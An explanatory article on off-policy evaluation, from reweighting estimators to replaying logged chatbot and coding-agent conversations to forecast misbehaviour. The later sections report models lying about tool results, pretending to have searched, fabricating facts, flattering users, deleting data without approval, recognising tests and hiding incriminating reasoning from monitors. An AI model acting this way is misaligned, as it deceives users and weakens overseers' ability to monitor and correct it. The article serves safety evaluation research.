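Statisticians call this the inverse-propensity estimator because it divides by the propensity, the old policy's probability of taking the logged action. For a policy that always gives long answers, every short answer gets a weight of zero. A long answer to a novice gets 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a long answer to an expert gets 1/0.2 = 5, because each of the 100 experts who received one represents five experts. The estimate is (200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5) / 1,000 = 70%. For a policy that always gives short answers, it is (40 × 5 + 320 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 60%, and both estimates equal the true values.

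### When reweighting is valid

The log has to contain the probability of each action, or enough information to reconstruct it. An analyst who has the probabilities doesn't need to know who is an expert, because the weights of 1.25 and 5 already account for expertise. Without them, an analyst who couldn't identify experts would see that half of all answers were long, give every answer a weight of 2, and get 58% and 72% again.

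The old policy must also have tried every action that the new policy might take. Suppose it had never given an expert a long answer. The estimate for always giving long answers would be 25%, because experts would contribute nothing. The average weight would be 0.5 instead of 1, a sign that half of the relevant cases are missing. Experts given long answers might all have succeeded or all have failed, so the log would show only that the true value lies between 25% and 75%.

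Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of n, which makes the estimate more stable. Here it would give 50%, the success rate of novices alone, and an analyst couldn't tell from the number that anything was wrong. Bottou and colleagues warn against this version when the old policy explored some possibilities poorly.

Finally, there must be no hidden confounding between the action and the outcome. Drawing the action at random with recorded probabilities rules this out, but confounding can still arise if users choose the answer length themselves. For example, people in a hurry may ask for short answers and also give up sooner.

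### Large weights and the doubly robust estimator

An estimate can be right on average and still be too noisy to use. If all 1,000 users had received long answers, the standard error of the success rate would be about 1.4 percentage points. Reweighting the log gives a standard error of about 4.6 points, mostly because the 100 experts with long answers each count five times. If the old policy had given long answers to only 1% of experts, about five experts would represent all 500, each with a weight of 100, and one more success among them would raise the estimate by ten points.

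The doubly robust estimator reduces this problem by adding a model that predicts outcomes. It averages the model's predictions for the new policy's actions, then uses the weighted log only to correct the model's errors:

V ≈ (1/n) Σ { g(xᵢ, new) + weightᵢ × [rᵢ − g(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

Here g(x, a) is the predicted outcome of action a, and g(x, new) is the average prediction over the actions the new policy might take. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the method is accurate if either the outcome model or the model of the old policy is good.

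The chatbot example shows why only the weights or the outcome model needs to be correct, not both. A crude outcome model that ignores expertise would predict 58% for every long answer, which is 8 points too high for novices and 32 points too low for experts. With the correct weights, the correction is (400 × 1.25 × −0.08 + 100 × 5 × 0.32) / 1,000 = 12 points, which brings the estimate to 70%. If the outcome model correctly predicted 50% for novices and 90% for experts, its errors would average zero within each group, so the estimate would be 70% whatever weight each group had. But an analyst who used the crude model and a weight of 2 for everyone would still get 58%.

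A good outcome model also reduces the noise, because the large weights multiply the model's small errors instead of whole outcomes. In the example, the correct model would lower the standard error from 4.6 to about 2.1 points. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in which the method consistently had lower variance than earlier ones.

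### Yahoo's random news articles

Recommender systems suit these methods because they choose among a limited number of items and can randomise the choice. Yahoo's front page featured one news story from a pool of about 20. For a group of visitors in November 2009, the system chose the story at random with equal probabilities, producing a log of about 40 million events. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used this log to test whether offline estimates match live results.

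Their method goes through the log one visit at a time. If the new algorithm picks the story that the visitor actually saw, the visit counts and the algorithm can learn from the click or its absence. Otherwise the method discards the visit. Keeping only the matching visits is equivalent to giving them a weight of 20 and the others zero. The method discards about 95% of the log.

Li and colleagues compared the estimated click rates with live click rates from a separate group of visitors, who saw the story with the highest estimate. The two were very close, both for individual stories and for each day. The researchers had to count one visitor's consecutive views of a story as a single visit, because visitors in the live group kept seeing the same story, and people may become less likely to click on a story they have already passed over.

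The system also had unrecorded business rules, such as forcing a story onto the page at certain times. When Li and colleagues tested algorithms that learn from clicks, these rules made the live click rates differ from the offline estimates. The researchers therefore calculated the ratio of the offline to the live rate for each algorithm on each day. The ratios for different algorithms moved together, with a regression slope of 1.02 between two simple algorithms and 1.11 between a simple and a personalised one. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is reliable for comparing algorithms even with the rules in place.

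That conclusion is safer for large differences than for small ones. A slope of 1.11 could mean that the method favours one algorithm by around a tenth. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues reported a gain of similar size from personalisation, 12.5%, also using random Yahoo traffic.

### Bing's random advertising thresholds

Random selection from a pool would be costly for a system that earns money from its choices. Bottou and colleagues instead added a small amount of randomness to Bing's advertising system. An advertisement needs a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For each page, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases.

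The researchers collected 22 million pages over five weeks. To estimate what would have happened with lower reserves, they gave more weight to pages that had happened to receive a low multiplier. In this way they estimated the number of prominent advertisements, clicks and revenue per page for a range of reserves. They could also use the same data to estimate the effects of changes nobody had in mind during the experiment, such as changing the reserves only for certain searches.

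A separate set of pages used reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomness slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements compared with the unmodified system, but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

Bottou and colleagues discarded pages with extremely large weights and calculated how far this could shift the answer, which gives a range like the 25% to 75% in the chatbot example. They reported this uncertainty separately from the uncertainty due to the limited number of pages. More data of the same kind reduces only the second. The intervals widened sharply for reserves outside the range that Bing had explored. If the old policy rarely tried the relevant values, analysts need a different experiment.

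Users see the advertisements on a page but not the reserve, and many different reserves would have produced the same page. The researchers therefore compared how likely each page was under the two policies, instead of how likely the exact reserve was. This let them make accurate estimates for a considerably wider range of reserves from the same data.

The estimates assume that users and advertisers don't react to the change over time. Bing assigned pages to the random and lower reserves regardless of who was searching, so nobody experienced lower reserves consistently for weeks. If people gradually learn to ignore advertisements when they see more of them, neither the estimates nor the test that confirmed them would have revealed it.

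### Why long responses break the method

A language model's action is an entire response, which it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weight of a response y is therefore a product over its tokens:

weight = Π new(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / old(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Small differences in token probability multiply over a response. If the new model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the old one, a 200-token response has a weight of about 17,000, compared with about 1/28,000 if each probability is 5% lower. A few responses with large weights can then determine the estimate.

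Some training methods keep the weights manageable by using the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this introduces a bias that depends on length. If every token's ratio were 1.05, a 20-token response and a 200-token response would both get a weight of 1.05, although their true weights would be about 2.7 and 17,000.

Low randomness limits which responses the log contains. At a temperature of zero, a model in principle always gives the same response to the same context, so the log has no data on the different response a new policy might give. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens have a similar effect, because any response containing an excluded token has a probability of zero.

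In conversations and agent runs, the probabilities of the environment's reactions cancel out when both policies face the same environment, so the analyst doesn't need to know how a website or a user behaves. But the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities have to be multiplied over every step. Suppose a new agent always takes one particular action where the old one chose evenly between two. After 20 such steps, about one logged run in a million would match the new agent's choices. Analysing each step separately would avoid these tiny probabilities, but it would leave out the effect of earlier actions on later contexts.

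### A test with five chatbot policies

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured how well reweighting works for chatbots. They used five policies to generate responses to 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a policy designed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 scored all the responses, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth, so the test measures agreement with GPT-5, not with human users.

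Reweighting the logged responses, with the weights scaled to sum to one, ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Generating fresh responses and scoring them with a cheaper grader, calibrated on a sample of GPT-5 scores, ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time.

One reason was error in the weights. For the identical copy they should all have been 1, but they varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the log's nominal size. (The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the novice–expert example it is 320 out of 1,000.) Landesberg and Narayan had recomputed the probabilities after the responses were written, and they suggest that differences in how the software splits text into tokens, or randomness in the service, may have corrupted the recomputed values. Recording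 the probabilities during generation might avoid some of these errors.

For the other three policies, the effective sample size was below 1%. The researchers then made the weights more even, which raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the ranking accuracy rose only to 47%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to poor coverage, since only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were typical of what the new policies would write.

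A high effective sample size may also be misleading. When all the weights are nearly equal, the estimate for any policy is close to the average score in the log. If the policies perform similarly, such estimates can be accurate but useless for ranking them. The results are consistent with this. With the unhelpful policy excluded, the typical error was about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.2 points for fresh responses.

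The doubly robust estimator had a ranking accuracy of 94.1%, no better than the 94.4% achieved with fresh responses alone. It relied almost entirely on its outcome model, and the weighted log added only noise. Landesberg and Narayan still think reweighting could be useful for short outputs, nearly identical policies, and choices among a few tools.

### Making the action smaller

Bottou and colleagues improved their estimates by reweighting based on what the user saw instead of the exact reserve price. Several recent methods for language models also replace the exact response with something that overlaps more between policies.

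*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats the choice of tool and conversational style as the action. It capped the weights at 50, and at most 0.29% reached that limit. However, the pilot had only 23 sessions, and the study evaluates each turn separately and doesn't claim to estimate a policy's long-term value. The approach also can't evaluate a new model that writes different text with the same tool and style. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the prompt as the action, which works even when the language model is available only through an API. To improve the choice of prompts, it weights each generated sentence by its likelihood across all the prompts that could have produced it.

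*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares whole responses by their meaning instead of their exact wording. It converts human-rated responses from an old model and unrated responses from a new one to embeddings. It then weights the old responses so that, as a group, their embeddings lie as close as possible to the new ones. The estimate is a grader's average score for the new responses, corrected by the weighted average of its errors on the old ones. This resembles the doubly robust estimator but doesn't need token probabilities.

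The method was tested on Chatbot Arena data, where it estimated how often people preferred GPT-4's responses to those of other models. With one way of combining several small graders, its estimates were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for the doubly robust estimator and 41.4 for plain reweighting. The advantage was less clear on another dataset, RewardBench 2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method's average error was 10.3 points and the doubly robust estimator's was 12.5, but the method's error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over ten repetitions, so the difference could be due to chance. The token probabilities weren't available, so the competing methods also had to estimate their weights with a classifier. They might have done better with the real probabilities.

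The method assumes that a grader makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. That assumption could fail when one word changes the meaning, as in "take it with food" and "don't take it with food". The method also requires responses from the new model, and Xiang and colleagues consider only single exchanges.

### Simulating the environment

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the long product of weights with a simulation. A model trained on old runs predicts what the environment returns after each action, such as the next page of a shopping site. The new agent acts in this simulated environment one step at a time, and another model predicts its reward. Liu and colleagues report that the method ranked agents correctly on several kinds of task and outperformed standard estimators.

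Liu and colleagues' simulator needs old runs that resemble what the new agent will do, and its errors can build up over many steps. It could also introduce bias, because it favours pages after which the new agent would be likely to act as the logged agents did. On a real website, the page that follows a given click doesn't depend on which agent will read it. Favouring these pages is meant to steer the simulated runs away from the old agents' behaviour and towards the new agent's, but it may make the environment look more familiar to the new agent than it would be.

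### When users choose the model

None of these methods solves the problem of hidden common causes. For example, if a service lets people pick their own model, those who like concise writing may choose a model known for it and also rate its summaries more highly. The model's average rating would then partly reflect its users' preference for concise writing.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine such a log with a small experiment that assigns models at random. The experiment shows how users in general rate a given output in a given context. They then generate outputs from each model for stored contexts, use the experiment's data to predict the outputs' ratings, and average the predictions. They prove that the experiment and the generated outputs are enough to estimate each model's value, provided that the experiment covers similar contexts and outputs. The large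 log can make the estimate more precise but isn't needed to make it valid. They compared six ways of using the log, including ignoring it, and none was best in every setting.

Their proof applies only to single exchanges in which the output depends solely on the recorded context and the model. Jin and Syrgkanis note that this condition generally fails in repeated or adaptive interactions, where hidden traits of the user can also affect the output.

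## Replaying logged conversations with a different model

Reweighting fails for long responses because the log almost never contains the text that the new model would have written. Replay avoids this problem because a developer gives the new model a logged context and grades the response it generates. As with reweighting, the mix of contexts stays fixed while the model changes. The user's reaction to the new response is unknown, but a grader can detect many behaviours from the response alone, such as a refusal or an invented source.

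### From old contexts to a forecast

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete everything after it.
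2. Let the candidate model write the next response, using software as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and use the share of flagged responses as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

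The graders are the same before and after release, so a gap between forecast and outcome can't come from rewording their instructions. But the forecast and outcome can match even if both are wrong, because a grader that raises false alarms before release will also raise them afterward.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The sample leaves out business accounts, coding agents, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate and sexual content to lying about the results of a tool. The grader, a GPT-5 model, labelled only the last response in each conversation.

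Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One was that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. The other was based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI reports results on this set in the system cards (safety reports) it publishes with new models.

The researchers preregistered their study by filing their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the replay software more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main analysis uses these new forecasts, so it doesn't test predictions made before the release. The researchers later corrected two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured replay.

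### Predicting the direction of change

To predict whether a behaviour will become more common, Williams and colleagues compare how often the new and old models show it in replayed conversations. A bias that affects both replays equally cancels out.

The researchers could compare replay with Challenging Prompts in 27 cases: nine categories of disallowed content in each of three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). When the researchers included categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, replay was right in 84% of the cases where the rate changed at least this much.

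The difference between 92% and 54% is five cases. In three of them, Challenging Prompts made no prediction because neither the old nor the new model had given any unsafe responses to its extremism prompts. Williams and colleagues count these ties as errors. Of the remaining ten cases, replay was right in nine and Challenging Prompts in seven.

In the other 14 cases, where the real rate changed less, replay was right in eight and Challenging Prompts in nine. It makes sense to look at large changes separately, because small ones are hard to predict and usually matter less. But the 1.5-fold threshold applies to the real change, which nobody knows before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* omits the threshold from its key points, so the 92% looks like the method's overall accuracy.

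The published rates give a rough idea of how far to trust a replay forecast of a large change. Replay forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases. The forecast direction was right in ten of those 12, and the real change was at least 1.5-fold in seven. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has good reason to investigate when replay forecasts a large change, though the sample is small and some of these cases are close to the threshold.

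### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold for the forecast rates. If a behaviour's true rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, a 1.5-fold error means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is partly because some behaviours are always far more common than others, which any sensible forecast will reflect. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

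The preregistered test didn't show that replay was better than reusing those rates. The test scored each forecast by how surprising the real number of cases would be if the forecast were true. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two-thirds of the time.

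Common behaviours have a large effect on this score. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 responses. Replay forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, close to the real rate of 207. Replay did badly on fabricated facts, which the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. It forecast 127, but the real rate was 322, closer to GPT-5.2's rate of 268. The overall result would have favoured replay if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have been much worse for replay if lying about tools were excluded.

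Williams and colleagues point out that replay was a better forecast than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with three of the other nine. Grouping the categories by how much they changed partly explains this contrast, because the previous rate is always wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and is almost right in categories that barely changed.

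Replay compared more favourably with Challenging Prompts, and its forecasts scored better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts made before the release.

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction and more than three times GPT-5.2's rate.

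Replay was more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search later found it in a replay of that model. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, of a fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They had predicted that none would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. A behaviour that occurred at that rate would be expected about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The result therefore supports the prediction if, as the researchers assumed, the search finds anything that occurs at least ten times.

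### Separating the replay environment from the context mix

A forecast can be wrong because the replay software differs from the live product, or because people bring different requests to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running a second replay after GPT-5.4's release. The forecast had given GPT-5.4 contexts from conversations with GPT-5.2, while the second replay used contexts from GPT-5.4's own real conversations.

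In the second replay, the model and the contexts are the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rate beyond chance must come from the replay environment. The two replays use the same model and software, so a difference between them comes from the contexts. The two errors multiply to give the total:

forecast / real rate = (own-context replay / real rate) × (forecast / own-context replay)

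Suppose a new model shows a behaviour 20 times per 100,000 responses in deployment. Replaying conversations with this model gives a rate of 10 per 100,000 on its own contexts and 15 on the old model's. The replay environment halves the rate, and the old contexts then raise it by half. Because these errors partly cancel, the forecast is 75% of the real rate, which makes the replay environment seem more accurate than it is.

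The replay environment was the main source of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed.

GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking differed greatly between two software environments, so a change in the live rate can't automatically be attributed to the model.

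The environment error still combines several possible causes, including the tools, the way the software generates text, and the removal of personal details. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that this removal may cause false positives for fabricated facts. A model might correctly repeat a name from the conversation but appear to have invented it because the software altered the original. The card's replay of disallowed content also leaves out other safeguards, so OpenAI expects real rates to be lower than its estimates.

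The context error also combines two differences that the decomposition doesn't separate. GPT-5.4's own conversations differ from GPT-5.2's in what users asked and in the model's earlier replies, which are part of the context.

Contexts can change considerably even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in weekly misbehaviour rates within a deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next, although the opposite was true for the quarter of categories with the greatest variation. An analyst who compares one week before a release with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

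According to the paper, OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the weekly variation isn't due to users alone. The sampled contexts came from a long period, and the paper concludes that using only the most recent traffic might have reduced the error.

OpenAI has since used replay in ways that account for these problems. Its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol compares that model's replay with a replay of GPT-5.5, so that shared errors cancel. OpenAI also checked the environment before release by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own contexts. The median error was again 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large to be explained by chance. This check helps the forecast only if the new model reacts to the artificial environment much as the old one did.

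The card forecasts 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so roughly one category in ten would appear to change by chance. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software, and a fair check requires keeping the whole measurement process fixed, not just the graders.

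### Whether the model treats a replay as a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Replay uses real requests, which should make it harder to recognise as a test.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified often came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

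The researchers also checked the reasoning that the model wrote before answering for signs of awareness of being tested. The reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations (about 54 cases) and 0.007% of replayed ones (about 21). That difference is unlikely to be chance, so the replay wasn't identical to real use. But both rates are far below the 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming.

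In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had started. A forecast requires a new model to continue an older model's conversations. The new model might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own, which this experiment doesn't test.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder because the agent's next action depends on files, servers and websites that may have changed since then. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because it might delete data or leak a password, which is the kind of behaviour the test is meant to predict.

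Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator received the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. It could run commands that needed only the code, but had to imitate the results of all other commands. The original session also let it reproduce temporary failures, which matters because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

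To test realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. When the simulator had all this information, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without it, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

A score near 50% shows that this judge couldn't tell the endings apart, but another judge might. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge. In the later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the simulated ending won 42% of the time. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is more informative. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, most of these rates were close to those in real use.

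OpenAI replayed the same internal coding contexts with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. OpenAI observed increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use. Because the replay gave both models the same contexts, different assignments can't fully explain the increase. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence is part of the cause, but the replay doesn't test this.

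OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders rely on that reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect.

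### Public conversations for outside researchers

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last response in each conversation and compared the results with real ChatGPT rates.

Replaying WildChat conversations gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to distinguish rare behaviours from common ones, but not to detect small differences between models.

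Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examine these replays more closely in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled ones contain at most two user messages. In 3% of the sample, the user only says hello. Yet GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in these contexts at a rate similar to that in real use. The behaviour therefore doesn't depend on a new habit among ChatGPT's users, so the model or its tools are a more likely cause.

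Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate most closely with agents, such as lying about tools and promising to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight categories of misalignment, including these six. The two numbers probably use different measures, but both are evidence that short chats are a poor substitute for agent sessions.

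Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. In the main study, the average error for misalignment was 2.5-fold when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1-fold when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers had access to OpenAI's own safety and sampling software. An outsider who calls the model through an API would get a different harness, and the results for calculator hacking show how much that can matter.

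Public contexts are useful partly because anyone can give them to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 graded whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios. The two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

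This agreement is surprising because Petri is designed to elicit serious failures such as deception. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about a model's tendency towards serious failures, or that ordinary mistakes may largely determine both scores. They don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI models. A second OpenAI grader gave almost the same order, but this doesn't rule out such a bias.

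### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Anthropic used replay differently in its guidance study, after finding that Claude was more sycophantic about relationships than about most other subjects. It selected conversations that users had shared through the feedback button where earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It then gave part of each conversation to a newer model as if that model had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. Because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, the sycophantic replies make it harder for the newer model to respond differently.

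In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. This suggests that the newer model is better at recovering when earlier replies in a conversation were sycophantic. It doesn't show how often sycophancy would occur in ordinary use, because a model that rarely flatters people in its first replies would rarely have to recover from them.

Selecting past failures also makes a later improvement likely even if nothing has changed. This is regression to the mean. Suppose a log contains 1,000 conversations, and a model is much more likely to be sycophantic in some than in others:

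| Conversations | Number | Chance of sycophancy | Sycophantic in the log | Sycophantic again on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 5% | 45 | about 2 |
| Hard | 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 9.5% | 95 | about 27 |

If a developer replays only the 95 failures with the same model, the model will fail again in about 27 of them, or 29%. The failure rate appears to drop from 100% to 29% because many of the original failures happened by chance. But 29% is still three times the model's true rate of 9.5%, because hard conversations are over-represented among the failures.

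Replaying the old model on the selected conversations corrects for failures that happened by chance, since both models then generate new responses. But the selection can still make the old model look worse if the two models fail in different kinds of conversation. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 10% of conversations, one only when people discuss relationships and the other only when they discuss money. If the developer selects failures of the first model, all of them will be about relationships, and the second model will appear never to be sycophantic. Anthropic's comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 could have this problem if many of the selected failures came from Opus 4.6 or similar models.

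OpenAI's Challenging Prompts have the same weakness, since OpenAI built them around cases where existing models weren't yet responding well. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. Such tests are still useful for checking whether a known problem persists.

Anthropic had trained the newer models on artificial relationship conversations based on the patterns it found. It doesn't claim to know how much that training contributed, because many other things changed between the models. Replay can show that two models respond differently to the same contexts. Finding out whether particular training data caused the difference would require comparing two models whose training differed only in that data.

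### What a single replayed response misses

Replay can find only failures that occur in the sampled contexts. OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling contexts where misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting the estimate to account for this. Oversampling wouldn't help if the failure depended on a feature too new to appear in the logged conversations.

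Even when both models are given the same logged conversation, the earlier replies in it come from the old model. If the old model has been flattering someone for ten turns, the new one may continue in the same tone even though it wouldn't have started that way. The replay would then underestimate the difference between the models. Replaying only the first response in each conversation would avoid this, but it would exclude behaviour that appears only in long conversations.

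A single response also can't show how the conversation would have continued. Suppose a new model agrees slightly more readily when a user first complains about a colleague. The grader may find nothing wrong with that response, but in real use the person might then make a stronger accusation and the model might agree again. After several turns, the conversation could reach a point that isn't in the old log. Over weeks, users can also adapt to the new model and change what they ask.

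Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments. Their contexts already include many long conversations, so the old log may cover most of the situations that matter for common behaviours. The result is less reassuring for behaviours that develop gradually, such as encouraging users to depend emotionally on the chatbot. Replay predicted 10.6 such cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 32.1.

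OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance with simulated users. A language model plays a person in difficulty and reacts to each of the tested model's replies, and a grader checks every reply. This can reveal problems that build up over many turns. But OpenAI designs these simulated users to be difficult, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

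## Changing one feature of the context to find what triggers a behaviour

Replay changes the model and keeps the context. A context edit does the opposite: an analyst keeps the model, changes one feature of the context, and generates the response again. For a feature that can be present or absent:

effect = average over contexts of [p(with the feature) − p(without the feature)]

Here p is the probability of the behaviour, which the analyst estimates from several responses to each version.

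Each context is compared with an edited copy of itself, so the user's background can't confound the result. In the earlier example with "please", such an edit would show no effect, even if the analyst didn't know which users were beginners. The guidance study left unclear whether pushback makes Claude more sycophantic. Replacing the user's objection with a neutral message, while keeping everything before it, would directly answer that question for the next reply. Developers use the same method when they remove single lines from a coding agent's system prompt.

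### Two agents that look alike until the reward moves

Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind used small simulated mazes to show why watching an agent isn't enough to explain its behaviour. In one maze, a corridor splits into a left and a right arm, with a reward at the end of one. The floor is always grass when the reward is on one side and sand when it is on the other. Two agents, A and B, both go left 99.6% of the time when the reward is on the left. We can't tell from a log of these runs whether each agent is following the reward or the floor.

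The researchers then moved the reward at random, independently of the floor:

| Share of runs in which the agent goes left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the left, floor matches as usual | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Reward placed on the left regardless of the floor | 53.6% | 99.6% |

Agent A had been following the floor. When the researchers set the floor instead, A went to the side that usually matches it at least 98.7% of the time, while B did so only about half the time. They differed because A had trained only on mazes in which floor and reward matched, while B had trained on all four combinations.

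The 53.6% is close to what an agent would get by ignoring the reward, since half of the floors now point left. A responds to each floor the same way in both rows, and only the mix of floors has changed. If A were deployed, its success rate would fall as soon as the floors stopped matching, and its developers might wrongly suspect that the policy had changed.

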